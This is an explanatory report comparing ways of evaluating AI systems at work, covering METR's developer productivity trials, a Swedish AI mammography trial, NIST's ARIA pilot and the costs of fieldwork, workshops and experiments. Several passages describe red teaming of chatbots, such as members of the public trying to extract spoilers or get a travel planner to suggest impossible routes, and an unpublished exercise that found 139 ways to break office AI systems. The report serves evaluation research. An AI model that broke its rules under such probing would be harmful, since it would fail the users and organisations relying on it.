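METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran its experiments on people doing their own jobs. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive with AI just because they split one job into several or produced longer code.

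The researchers measured the change in time as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19 percent longer with AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Expert forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine-learning specialists 38 percent. The developers' error is more surprising because they were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long.

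The timings alone could not explain the slowdown, so Becker and colleagues turned to methods closer to fieldwork. They labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity, interviewed the developers, and looked for evidence on 21 possible causes, finding support for five. The developers were over-optimistic about AI and knew their projects very well. The projects were large and old, the AI's suggestions were unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of them), and the AI lacked knowledge of the project that nobody had written down. The Canadian scheduling system left out the same kind of tacit knowledge. Becker and colleagues call their analysis of causes speculative, because 16 people are too few to test so many explanations.

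In an earlier trial at Google, by contrast, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers a set task and estimated that AI made them about 21 percent faster, with a wide margin of error (*How much does AI impact development speed?*). The two results are compatible because the tools were different, and a set task gives a developer less chance to benefit from years of working on the same code.

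METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the slowdown itself. This lesson matters for every interview or survey in which workers say how much time a tool saves them, including those with British social workers. The social workers may still be right, because someone who now goes home on time after years of late evenings has better evidence than a feeling of speed. Self-reported speedups can be very large, however, and the median respondent in METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

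METR measured the slowdown in early 2025 and began a second trial with newer tools that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the new results.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
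| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

By then, more developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part told METR (2026) that they were holding some tasks back. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Withholding such tasks can make the measured time saving far too low. For example, a developer might have eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 percent, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to about 18, a saving of 67 percent. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial will record a saving of only 10 percent.

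METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and developers who did something else while an agent ran couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and treats the estimates in the table as a likely lower bound.

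A participant in the first trial had already noticed the problem. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large open-ended ones that were hard to write up neatly. The developers knew about a flaw in the design that timing their work would not have revealed, and METR learned how common it was by asking them. If a few developers had helped plan the second trial, they might have predicted it.

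METR's latest design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The researchers set the task, so participants could not withhold it. But the result compares a newer model with an older one and does not show how either compares with working without AI. It also comes from a single task and gives up the main strength of the first trial, which was that developers did their own work.

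### Mammograms for 100,000 women

Unlike these trials, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening followed what happened to patients, on a scale that no fieldworker could match. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-supported screening with the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women were assigned to the AI group and 52,872 to the other between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

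The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. These include cancers that the screening missed, so they are a much better check than another radiologist's opinion, which is mostly what the managers at Urbanside had for their mammogram tool. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay (2026). That is 12 percent fewer, but only about 82 women against 93, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers could conclude that screening with AI was no worse.

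A rule of thumb shows why even this trial was too small to show more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two rates that average *p*, each group needs about

16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

people. For rates of 1.76 and 1.55 per 1,000, that is about 600,000 women in each group.

The trial did find a clearer difference in sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches:

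sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Epocrates reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers caught at screening, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups, so false alarms were equally common. This is strong evidence that the AI helped to find more cancers. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, while the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which turn up between screenings. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore came from the 80 or so extra cancers found at screening. Some of these would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The AI group also had fewer invasive and fewer large interval cancers, which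 is encouraging, but the figures can't show how many women in each group benefited.

The trial's results also don't show why the AI helped, because the trial introduced several changes together. The AI's marks may have drawn radiologists' eyes to things they would have missed, or the risk score may have made them look harder at the scans it ranked highest. They may also have been less tired because they had fewer scans to read twice. A hospital planning to copy the Swedish programme needs to know which change mattered, because it might otherwise leave that one out. A researcher in the reading room could see whether radiologists slow down for high-risk scans, and whether they look at the image before or after the AI's marks. A second trial could then remove the marks for half the scans.

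### From a field finding to a rate

Fieldwork or workers' reports can supply a specific hypothesis, and an experiment can then test it and estimate how often the failure occurs. Penda Health came close to this when staff shadowed clinicians during a randomised rollout. Becker and colleagues, by contrast, measured the slowdown first and then looked for causes.

In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2026) watched 21 students and five professional developers build part of a web application with ChatGPT. They sorted 92 failures into nine types, including incomplete answers and lost context. Seventeen of the 26 people gave up on the tool, and an unhelpful response was associated with 11 times the odds of giving up. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a person with a 20 percent chance of giving up would go to about 73 percent. When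 the team repeated the task with new participants and GPT-5.1, the model wrote better code in some single exchanges, but the same types of failure appeared.

However, this was a set task in a study session, and the team did not randomly assign unhelpful responses. People who explained their problem badly may have received worse answers and also been more inclined to quit. Tie and colleagues also found that each additional prompt was associated with a 17 percent lower chance of abandonment, but this may only reflect that people who quit stop sending prompts. To test whether unhelpful answers cause people to give up, researchers would have to control the answers.

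In the South Korean trial of Care Fish, the four social workers caught the AI's mistakes while re-entering its notes into their own records. This suggests that retyping notes may help people catch errors, which an experiment could test. Researchers could plant known errors in practice notes, randomly assign social workers either to retype the notes or to read and approve them, and count the errors that got through. If retyping caught 60 percent of errors and reading caught 40 percent, the experiment would need about 100 planted errors per group by the rule of thumb. In practice it would need more, because results for several errors checked by the same person are not independent.

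Planting errors keeps the experiment small. With real notes, researchers would need almost 2,400 in each group to detect a fall in serious errors from 2 percent of notes to 1 percent, and someone would have to check every note against its recording. Social workers should help choose which errors to plant, because an outsider would think of wrong names and invented symptoms but might not recognise the language about a child that one British social worker called "horrific".

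## What each method finds, misses and costs

Research methods can complement each other, as when social workers choose the errors for an experiment. The best way to find other ways they do this would be to apply several methods to one AI system and compare the failures each one finds. No published study appears to have done this with ethnography, workshops, red teaming and benchmarks.

Few studies combine even two kinds of evidence. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating AI agents. Of these, 83 percent used technical measures such as task success, 30 percent used human-centred measures such as trust or fit with the workflow, and 15 percent used both. Only 5 percent measured anything over time. *CIRCLE* (2026) sets out six stages for combining methods,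 including consulting the people concerned and monitoring the system in use, but it doesn't compare what the methods find.

### Three tests of the same applications

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from NIST's three-level testing programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. In the three tasks, a television assistant had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, a meal planner had to respect dietary restrictions, and a travel planner had to stick to facts. The tasks stood in for more serious risks. For example, withholding a plot twist represented withholding personal or dangerous information.

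NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes the three levels. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a short fixed list of prompts, much like a small benchmark. The meal planner was given eight, including a request for hamburgers suitable for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, members of the public tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting the travel planner to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Anyone over 18 living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025). In field testing, people used the applications for their normal purpose and then filled in a questionnaire.

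Annotators read and judged the conversations. NIST turned their judgements and the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application would not do its job reliably. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television assistant | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
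| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each used a different model for a different task. But the kind of test that produced the worst score was different for each application.

The television assistant shows how this can happen. The typical field tester reported no spoilers but gave the assistant only middling ratings for being helpful, complete and satisfying. Red teamers, who were trying to extract spoilers, had more success, and annotators recorded many broken rules in the red teamers' conversations. A developer who saw only the red-team results would have strengthened the safeguards, perhaps making the assistant even less helpful.

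The meal planner's result is harder to explain. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Branching Out* that users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that the model may have struggled with isolated scripted requests, or that the prompts may have been unlike real use. They also note that the high score came from very few conversations. Each application's overall score was the worst of its three results, so these few conversations also determined the meal planner's overall score.

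The published scores are based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated conversations, with no estimate of uncertainty. The judgements were also difficult, and 111 of the 741 raw answers to whether an application had broken its rules were "unable to determine". Field testers could also miss failures, since someone planning a trip to an unfamiliar city may not realise that a landmark is invented.

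The pilot is therefore reasonable evidence that one kind of test can't replace another, but it can't show which is most accurate. It also covered only outputs and interaction. The people planning meals for the test had no manager, queue of patients or record that a colleague would read later, and NIST said only that it might add effects on the workforce later. NIST has since concentrated on guidance. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) helps organisations assemble their own assessments from several kinds of test, and it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

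### Four methods and one piece of software

Software researchers made a more thorough comparison long before generative AI. In *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World*, Jeffries, Miller and colleagues (1991) had four groups look for problems in the same unreleased product, Hewlett-Packard's graphical interface to the Unix operating system.

Four interface specialists separately inspected the interface over two weeks. In a usability test, a professional watched six PC users who didn't know Unix attempt ten tasks. Three software engineers checked the interface against 62 written guidelines, and three other engineers did a "cognitive walkthrough", going through typical tasks step by step and asking whether a user would know what to do. Seven raters then scored the severity of every problem.

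| Method | Problems found | In the most severe third | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' inspection | 105 | 28 | 35 |
| Usability test | 31 | 18 | 199 |
| Guidelines | 35 | 12 | 86 |
| Cognitive walkthrough | 35 | 9 | 43 |

The specialists needed about 20 minutes to find each problem, while the usability test needed more than six hours. Half of the specialists' findings were among the least severe, compared with two of the 31 from the usability test, but the specialists still needed much less time per severe problem. The raters could usually tell which problems came from real users and may have scored those as more severe as a result.

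However, the usability test revealed a failure that the other methods would probably have missed. One participant accidentally deleted their home directory and then could not log in again. Jeffries and colleagues found it hard to imagine a general guideline or walkthrough task that would have exposed this. A company that used only the cheapest method might have shipped the product with the fault.

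The study doesn't report how many problems the four methods found in common. The researchers removed duplicates only within each group, so the product had at least 105 known problems and at most 206. The four specialists' findings overlapped little. They filed 121 valid reports describing 105 different problems, so only 16 reports were repeats. At least 89 problems therefore came from just one specialist, and no specialist found more than 42.

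Holyer (1993) complained that many methods were unreliable because individual evaluators had too much influence on the results, which usability researchers call the evaluator effect. A comparison of one ethnographer with one red teamer would therefore partly measure differences between the two people. Even a written procedure doesn't remove the influence of experience. The engineers with the guidelines found only 13 problems by applying them. They found most of the others by chance or already knew about them from using the product.

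More recent work on AI shows similar differences between judges. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten experts testing a system that answers questions about research papers. All ten compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check the citations. A simple program could have checked every citation, but it would have missed an error that one expert caught, in which the system treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts based their criteria on specialist knowledge, while lay users based theirs on what they needed to know and how they wanted it presented. Criteria written by language models were often generic.

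### When more sessions help

The formula for an attacker's repeated tries also shows when it makes sense to repeat a research method and when to change it. If each session independently reveals a failure with probability *p*, the chance that *n* sessions reveal it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a researcher spends 23 sessions with the clerks, one more than Bhardwaj and Faraj did. If a failure appears in one session in 20, the researcher has a 69 percent chance of encountering it. If it appears in one in 100, the chance falls to 21 percent. A 95 percent chance would take 59 sessions for the more common failure and 299 for the rarer one. At almost four hours each, 299 sessions would mean more than 1,100 hours of shadowing.

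The value of *p* depends on how often the failure occurs and whether the researcher recognises it. An observer who doesn't know the hospital's procedure codes could watch a surgeon enter a misleading one every week without noticing. A short conversation with a clerk could raise *p* much more than another month of watching.

For some failures, *p* is zero. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) makes this point about studies in which automated red teaming found more weaknesses than people did, at lower cost. These studies measured how thoroughly each side searched a set of harms that developers had chosen in advance. A harm outside that set can't appear in the results, whoever searches. Gaikwad found such a gap in a current open-weight model, where prompts in other languages produced harms that English benchmarks missed and that even ten thousand more English prompts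 would not have revealed.

Gaikwad makes a good case that testing needs evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers', but that doesn't mean these evaluators have to test by hand. Once somebody has thought of testing in Thai, a program can write thousands of Thai prompts. Once clerks have explained how surgeons choose codes, a program can search years of records for suspicious codes.

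A second method helps even when the total effort stays the same. Suppose a hospital can run 20 sessions and its system has two failures. Each red-teaming session has a 20 percent chance of revealing the first failure and no chance of revealing the second, and these chances are reversed for shadowing. Twenty red-teaming sessions would give the hospital a 99 percent chance of finding the first failure and no chance of finding the second. Ten sessions of each method would give it an 89 percent chance of finding each failure.

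Real sessions are seldom independent. A researcher who spends 23 days with the same clerk will see many of the same habits again and will probably learn less than the formula implies. Observation in the spring will also miss a failure that occurs only when new junior doctors arrive in August.

### Estimating what nobody has found

When two methods examine the same system, the overlap between their findings can give a rough estimate of how many failures it has. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next.

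Suppose fieldwork finds 20 failures and workshops find 15, of which three were already on the fieldwork list. The workshops found three of the 20 known failures, or 15 percent. If they also found 15 percent of all failures, then the total is about

20 × 15 ÷ 3 = 100.

The two methods have found 32 different failures between them, so about 68 would remain.

The estimate assumes that each method is equally likely to find any failure, and that the two methods find failures independently of each other. Obvious failures break the first assumption. For example, a system might have 100 failures, ten of them so obvious that both methods always find them. If each method also finds a random tenth of the other 90, each will find 19 failures, and about 11 of them will be the same. The formula then gives a total of about 33, a third of the true number.

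Methods that find failures at different levels cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high, because they find few of the same failures. Red teaming might find 20 errors in a system's outputs while fieldwork finds 15 problems in the workflow. If the two methods had no findings in common, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate, even if those 35 failures were all there were.

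The estimate also depends heavily on which reports count as the same failure. "The model underestimates this surgeon's operations" could be a separate failure from "the surgeon enters a misleading code" or a consequence of it. In the first example, one fewer match would raise the estimate from 100 to 150, and one more would lower it to 75. Some lists of problems also have no natural limit. The Hewlett-Packard specialists reported about 30 problems each on average. If only two specialists reported each repeated problem, any pair had about three in common, which implies more than 300 problems in one interface. Many of these would probably be matters of taste.

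A small overlap is still a reason not to stop early, but researchers should compare the two lists before relying on it. If both lists contain the same kinds of failure but share few cases, there are probably many more to find. The overlap gives little idea of the total if the lists contain different kinds of failure.

### Which failures each method can reach

No method covers all four levels of failure well. The table summarises how each method performed in the studies described so far, but a well-designed study could do better.

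| Method | Output | Interaction | Workflow | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Strong for errors that developers have defined | Limited | Very little | Very little |
| Red teaming | Strong, especially for rare or provoked errors | Good if testers act as ordinary users | Little | Little, unless it starts before the system exists |
| Ethnography | Only errors that occur during a visit | Strong | Strong | Strong with access to meetings |
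| Action research | Good for errors that matter to the work | Strong, including changes over time | Strong | Depends on what managers allow |
| Co-design workshops | Good at defining errors | Good with a live task | Limited to what people can describe | Depends on who is in the room |
| Interviews and failure reports | Only errors that people notice | Moderate | Good | Good if workers can speak safely |
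| Controlled experiments | Strong for measuring known errors | Strong for a chosen question | Good only in a real workplace | Little |

Two methods can reach the same level and still produce different evidence. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, gives the hypothetical example of a secondary school worried that pupils will let a chatbot think for them. In a field test, pupils would spend 10 to 15 minutes on a quiz with the chatbot's help, and evaluators would see whether they objected when it marked a correct answer wrong. In a one-day red-teaming workshop, teachers, pupils, administrators and computing staff would try to get the chatbot to let pupils skip the learning, for instance by writing a whole essay for them.

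The field test would show what pupils do, and the workshop would show how easily the chatbot lets them do it. A pupil might never think of asking for the whole essay, or might copy one from a friend without using the chatbot. Briggs and colleagues note that a field test can record such workarounds only if evaluators prepare to look outside the software. To find out whether pupils learn less over a year, the school would need a longer study with a comparison group.

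The right order for using these methods depends on what the organisation already knows. If nobody can say why a tool disappoints its users, a benchmark is a poor place to start, because nobody yet knows what it should measure. If nurses have already described a specific dangerous error, six months of observation would be a slow way to find out how often it occurs.

### What the methods cost

Few studies publish a full budget, so the next table gives rough orders of magnitude based on the studies in this and earlier sections.

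| Method | Researchers' time | Professionals' time | Calendar time | Access needed | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | High to build, low to rerun | Low, unless they write the tasks | Months to build, hours to run | Model and test data | Expert pay and computing |
| Red teaming | Days to months | Low, unless specialists test | Days to months | A working system | Testers' pay |
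| Ethnography | Often 100 hours or more on site, plus analysis | Low to moderate | Often 8 to 11 months | Offices, clinics and meetings | Researchers' salaries |
| Action research | High throughout | High, on top of normal work | Months to a year per cycle | Permission to change the work | Salaries, engineering and training |
| Co-design workshops | Weeks of preparation and analysis | An hour to two days each | Weeks to months | Staff with time to attend | Replacement staff, travel and pay |
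| Interviews and failure reports | Moderate | Minutes per report, up to 90 minutes per interview | Weeks to months | Trust and privacy | Researchers' salaries |
| Controlled experiments | High | Hours to months each | Months to years | Permission to assign AI at random | Participants' pay and follow-up |

Ethnography mostly takes up the research team's time, while a workshop takes up its participants' time. The two sessions at the journalism workshop took 69 hours of practitioners' time, and the maths teachers' summit took about 122 working days. Even for a one-day workshop, a ward that sends three nurses has to find three others to cover for them.

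Researchers' choices of method suggest that time and access matter. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build or manage AI in companies. Interviews were used in 106 studies and workshops in 26, but only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues describe the rare methods as more specialised or resource-intensive. Most of this literature therefore reports what people said about their work, with little direct observation to check it against.

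Combining methods requires more coordination. According to Technical.ly, about 20 people were due to contribute to the ARIA pilot, including social scientists, statisticians and computer scientists, none of them full-time. A small charity or clinic couldn't assemble a team like that. It could still spend a morning watching staff use a new tool, ask three of them separately what goes wrong, and turn the worst problem into a dozen test cases to run after every update.

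### Do models change faster than field studies finish?

By the time a field study is published, it may describe a model that nobody uses any more, and several of the studies have this problem. ARIA's red teaming took place in September and October 2024, but NIST published its report in November 2025. The Oxford experiment on medical advice tested models from late 2024, and its results appeared in 2026.

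None of the workplace researchers repeated their fieldwork after a change of model, which would be the best test of the objection. Two groups studying programmers did repeat their work with newer tools. METR thinks the slowdown it measured had probably become a speed-up a year later, while Tie and colleagues found the same types of failure as before.

These results suggest that a measured effect goes out of date sooner than a description of how an AI system fails. A better model changes how much time a programmer saves. It may also make lost context less common, but developers still have reason to test for it. Findings about the surrounding work, such as why surgeons enter a misleading code, can stay accurate even longer.

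The difference grows with each update. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the findings about outputs and 90 percent of the findings about the workflow remain true after each new model arrives. After three new models, about 13 percent of the output findings would still hold, compared with 73 percent of the workflow findings.

The objection is much stronger when an update changes the tool's role. If a note-taking tool starts to file its own notes, what researchers learned while social workers were retyping them may no longer apply. The same is true when an assistant that answered questions becomes an agent that books appointments. Someone would have to observe the work again, and a year-long study would be too slow.

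But much of the delay comes after the observation, while researchers analyse and publish the results, and people at the site don't have to wait for that. Penda's engineers fixed the slow responses during the rollout, and the team in Thailand changed the procedure for rejected images before its study had ended. An organisation that wants to improve its own system can act on field notes within days, although someone elsewhere deciding whether to buy it has to wait for stronger evidence.

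Some forms of field research are faster. Ojewale and colleagues collected their students' reports in two weeks. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes FRAME, a forum at Virginia State University designed to test commercial AI with large panels of remote participants and release results regularly. A panel can test a new model much sooner than an ethnographer can arrange access to a hospital. However, studying participants who work alone at home won't show what happens when a colleague relies on their notes the next day.

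Jafari Meimandi and colleagues discuss a related objection, that extra measures slow development and discourage innovation. The delay would be serious if every release had to wait for a new field study, but few releases change the work enough to need one. A developer can run benchmarks and known failure cases on every version, and send researchers back to the workplace when the tool gains new capabilities or users, or when failure reports change in ways nobody can explain.

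### Who controls access and publication

Even a quick, affordable study needs the employer's permission. Employers also decide which sites researchers visit, when they come and which meetings they attend. If a hospital offers only its best-run ward, researchers can't observe failures on the understaffed one. More sessions on the same ward won't reveal them, just as more English prompts won't reveal failures in Thai.

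This selection could bias the published record in either direction. Organisations that are proud of a tool may be more willing to admit researchers, which would make failures look rarer than they are. Others may invite researchers because something has already gone wrong. Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing sites at random from all those using a tool and reporting how many refused. They could also ask for access to night shifts and busy periods before the study begins, when the employer knows less about what the researchers might find.

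When study sites are anonymous, other researchers can't visit them to check the findings, and patients can't find out whether their own hospital was involved. But anonymity probably made the studies at Urbanside and at the Institute for the Future of Work's eight employers possible, and it lets staff speak more freely. Where possible, researchers can publish their observation guide, the types of evidence behind each finding and the conditions that caused each failure, so that others can look for the same failure elsewhere.

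Red-team results can stay hidden as well. In October 2024, participants tested office software from four AI suppliers at a security conference in Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues, who describe the exercise's design, say an undisclosed US government partner helped to organise it. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the testers found 139 new ways to break the systems, but the results were not published, reportedly for political reasons. The suppliers may have fixed the faults, but organisations with similar software had no chance to check for them.

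Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed list of weaknesses can help attackers until suppliers have fixed them. Secrecy is harder to justify for most workflow failures. Knowing that a clinic's connection is slow doesn't help anyone attack it, but it could help another clinic avoid buying a system that depends on a fast one. An agreement made at the start can allow a delay for security flaws and set a fixed date for publishing other failures.

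Organisations can also use research for show. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) argues that using red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater". Its review found little agreement on what red teaming should cover, how to judge it or what should happen afterwards, so a company can truthfully say it has red-teamed a model without revealing much about how safe the model is.

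Participation carries the same risk. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which machine-learning projects could exploit the people they involve while using that involvement to look responsible. A company might invite nurses to a workshop after it has signed a contract with their hospital, ask them to choose the colour of an alert, and then announce that nurses helped design the system. The nurses would have given up an afternoon and made the product look more credible without any say in whether the hospital should use it.

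Participation is more likely to have been real if participants could change the question, as the Örebro railway workers did, and if someone with authority had to respond to what they said. The number of people consulted is a poor guide. For each recommendation, the organisation could record its decision, the reason and the person responsible, then send the list back to the participants. Managers may have good reasons to reject many recommendations, but if they accept only those that cost nothing, or can't explain why they rejected the rest, the participants had little influence.

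Even a workshop held for show can reveal a real failure, because nurses may still describe a dangerous alert. If the organisation then does nothing and doesn't explain why, the nurses will have less reason to mention the next one.

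## Turning findings into specifications and tests

Before a hospital can test software against a nurse's account of a dangerous alert, someone has to turn that account into a statement that people who weren't involved can check on later versions. This takes seven steps: recording the episode, stating the failure in general terms, finding its cause and level, writing a requirement, building test cases or rubric criteria, setting a passing threshold, and monitoring the system after release.

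### From an episode to a requirement

The developers of the Canadian hospital's scheduling tool gave priority to "previously cancelled" (PC) patients, but the tool counted only cancellations on the day of surgery. Patients did not get this priority if the hospital had cancelled the night or the week before. A clerk told Bhardwaj and Faraj about a man who "didn't get PC" even though he had chartered a plane to get there and the hospital had then cancelled his operation.

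The study doesn't follow the case any further. The table's middle column comes from the study, and the right-hand column illustrates what a hospital could do.

| Step | Reported in the study | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded episode | The clerk's remark about the man who chartered a plane | Time of the cancellation, the reason, who decided, and what the tool displayed |
| Failure statement | Earlier cancellations didn't count, even when they were just as disruptive | "When the hospital cancels an operation before the day of surgery, the patient gets no priority for a new date." |
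| Cause and level | The tool captured only same-day cancellations | The organisation's definition of a cancellation, built into the tool |
| Requirement | Not reported | "If the hospital cancels a confirmed operation for its own reasons, however early, the tool must give the patient 'previously cancelled' priority." |
| Test cases | Not reported | Three cases, described below |
| Acceptance threshold | Not reported | Every version passes all three |
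| Monitoring | Not reported | A monthly comparison of the hospital's cancellations with the patients who received priority |

The clerk's remark leaves out facts needed for the later steps, including the time of the cancellation. The tool was still in development, so the clerk may have been describing a label that the hospital already used. If so, the developers had copied a narrow definition, and a better model using the same records would copy it too. Someone could find out whether the hospital already used the label by spending an afternoon checking how staff had recorded ten early cancellations.

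A failure statement should give the condition, the behaviour and the consequence, but not the remedy. "The tool needs a field for travel" proposes a remedy before anyone has asked whether travel is the problem. The tool would have handled a patient who came by bus in the same way as the one who came by plane.

The requirement needs more careful wording, because people will build exactly what it describes. Without the words "for its own reasons", a patient who postponed surgery to go on holiday would also get priority. Without "confirmed", a patient with only a provisional date might too.

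### Three test cases and a dispute

These test cases are also illustrations. Each would catch a different mistake.

| Test case | Required result | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| At 8 p.m. the evening before surgery, the hospital cancels to make room for a trauma patient | Priority | The original failure |
| Six days before surgery, the patient asks to postpone | No priority | A fix that counts every cancellation |
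| The record shows a cancellation a week before surgery but gives no reason | The tool asks a clerk | A guess that nobody notices |

If the priority rule is ordinary code, it gives the same answer every time, so running each case once per update is enough. A tool that used a language model to work out who had cancelled from clerks' notes would need many more cases, because it could get one note right and a similar one wrong.

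A tool could pass all three tests and hospital staff could still argue about who should go first. The man who chartered a plane would now have priority, but should he go ahead of someone who has waited eleven months and never had a cancellation? If the cost of the journey counts, should an expensive flight count for more than a day's wages lost by a patient who came by bus? The staff already disagreed about how to weigh waiting time against urgency.

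A test can show whether the tool follows the hospital's chosen order, but not whether that order is fair. Someone with the authority to decide has to choose the order, give reasons and set a date to reconsider it. Until they do, the specification can require the tool to leave such cases to a clerk, and a tester can check that it does.

### Describing the error precisely

A failure statement also depends on who writes it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, the study of a system that answers questions about research papers, compared the faults that scientists and a model developer noticed. Two scientists asked the system 68 questions about papers they had written, and they and the developer labelled the faults in the answers. Of the 49 labels, the scientists and the developer both used 20, only the scientists used 15 and only the developer used 14.

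One question was about how engineers had tested a set of microphones before using it. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail. The scientist saw that the answer had left out the main early test, which had produced most of the lessons, and labelled the fault as chronological. A developer working from "lacks detail" might ask the model for longer answers, which could still omit the test.

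The researchers condensed the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, invented content, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting faults and system failures. They kept incorrect and incomplete answers apart because the remedies differ. A wrong number needs to be checked against the source, while a missing one may require a better search of the document.

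Ten more scientists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* then judged answers about their own papers, first freely and then with a list of questions based on the schema. Without the list, all ten noticed misinterpretations of their work, but only one noticed false citation details, such as a wrong author or journal. Eight found false citation details with the list. The list seems most useful for errors that look normal. Part of the gain may have come from taking a second look, since no comparison group looked twice without the list. The system used Mixtral, an older and fairly small model, so the number of errors would probably differ today, but the patterns are still a useful starting point for writing tests.

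### How experts' standards reached a chatbot

Writing criteria with experts takes longer than labelling a few answers, and teams are tempted to write more and more of the criteria without them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at a private American university. A team of three was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching, with help from specialists at the university's teaching centre. Szymanski joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, observed its work for 70.8 hours and interviewed the developers and experts.

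The team first wanted recordings of real consultations, but recording could have discouraged lecturers from speaking openly. It staged some conversations instead, which produced too little usable text. The developers then built a simulated lecturer and paid 18 experts to advise it in writing. This produced more than 130 dialogues, still too few to train the chatbot, so the team used them as examples for creating 1,000 synthetic ones. It had no time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly and judged only what the chatbot produced after training on them.

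The developers first drafted the evaluation criteria from online advice about good teaching consultations. They found the draft too generic and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with an LLM judge's scores, and clarified the wording where they disagreed with the judge. But they couldn't rerun the judge during the session to see whether the new wording changed its scores, and they made only minor edits.

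The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot, but reading each conversation, deciding which criteria applied and justifying every rating proved too tedious. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how the experts would judge. They also used the LLM judge, and tried different prompts until its rankings came closer to the human ones.

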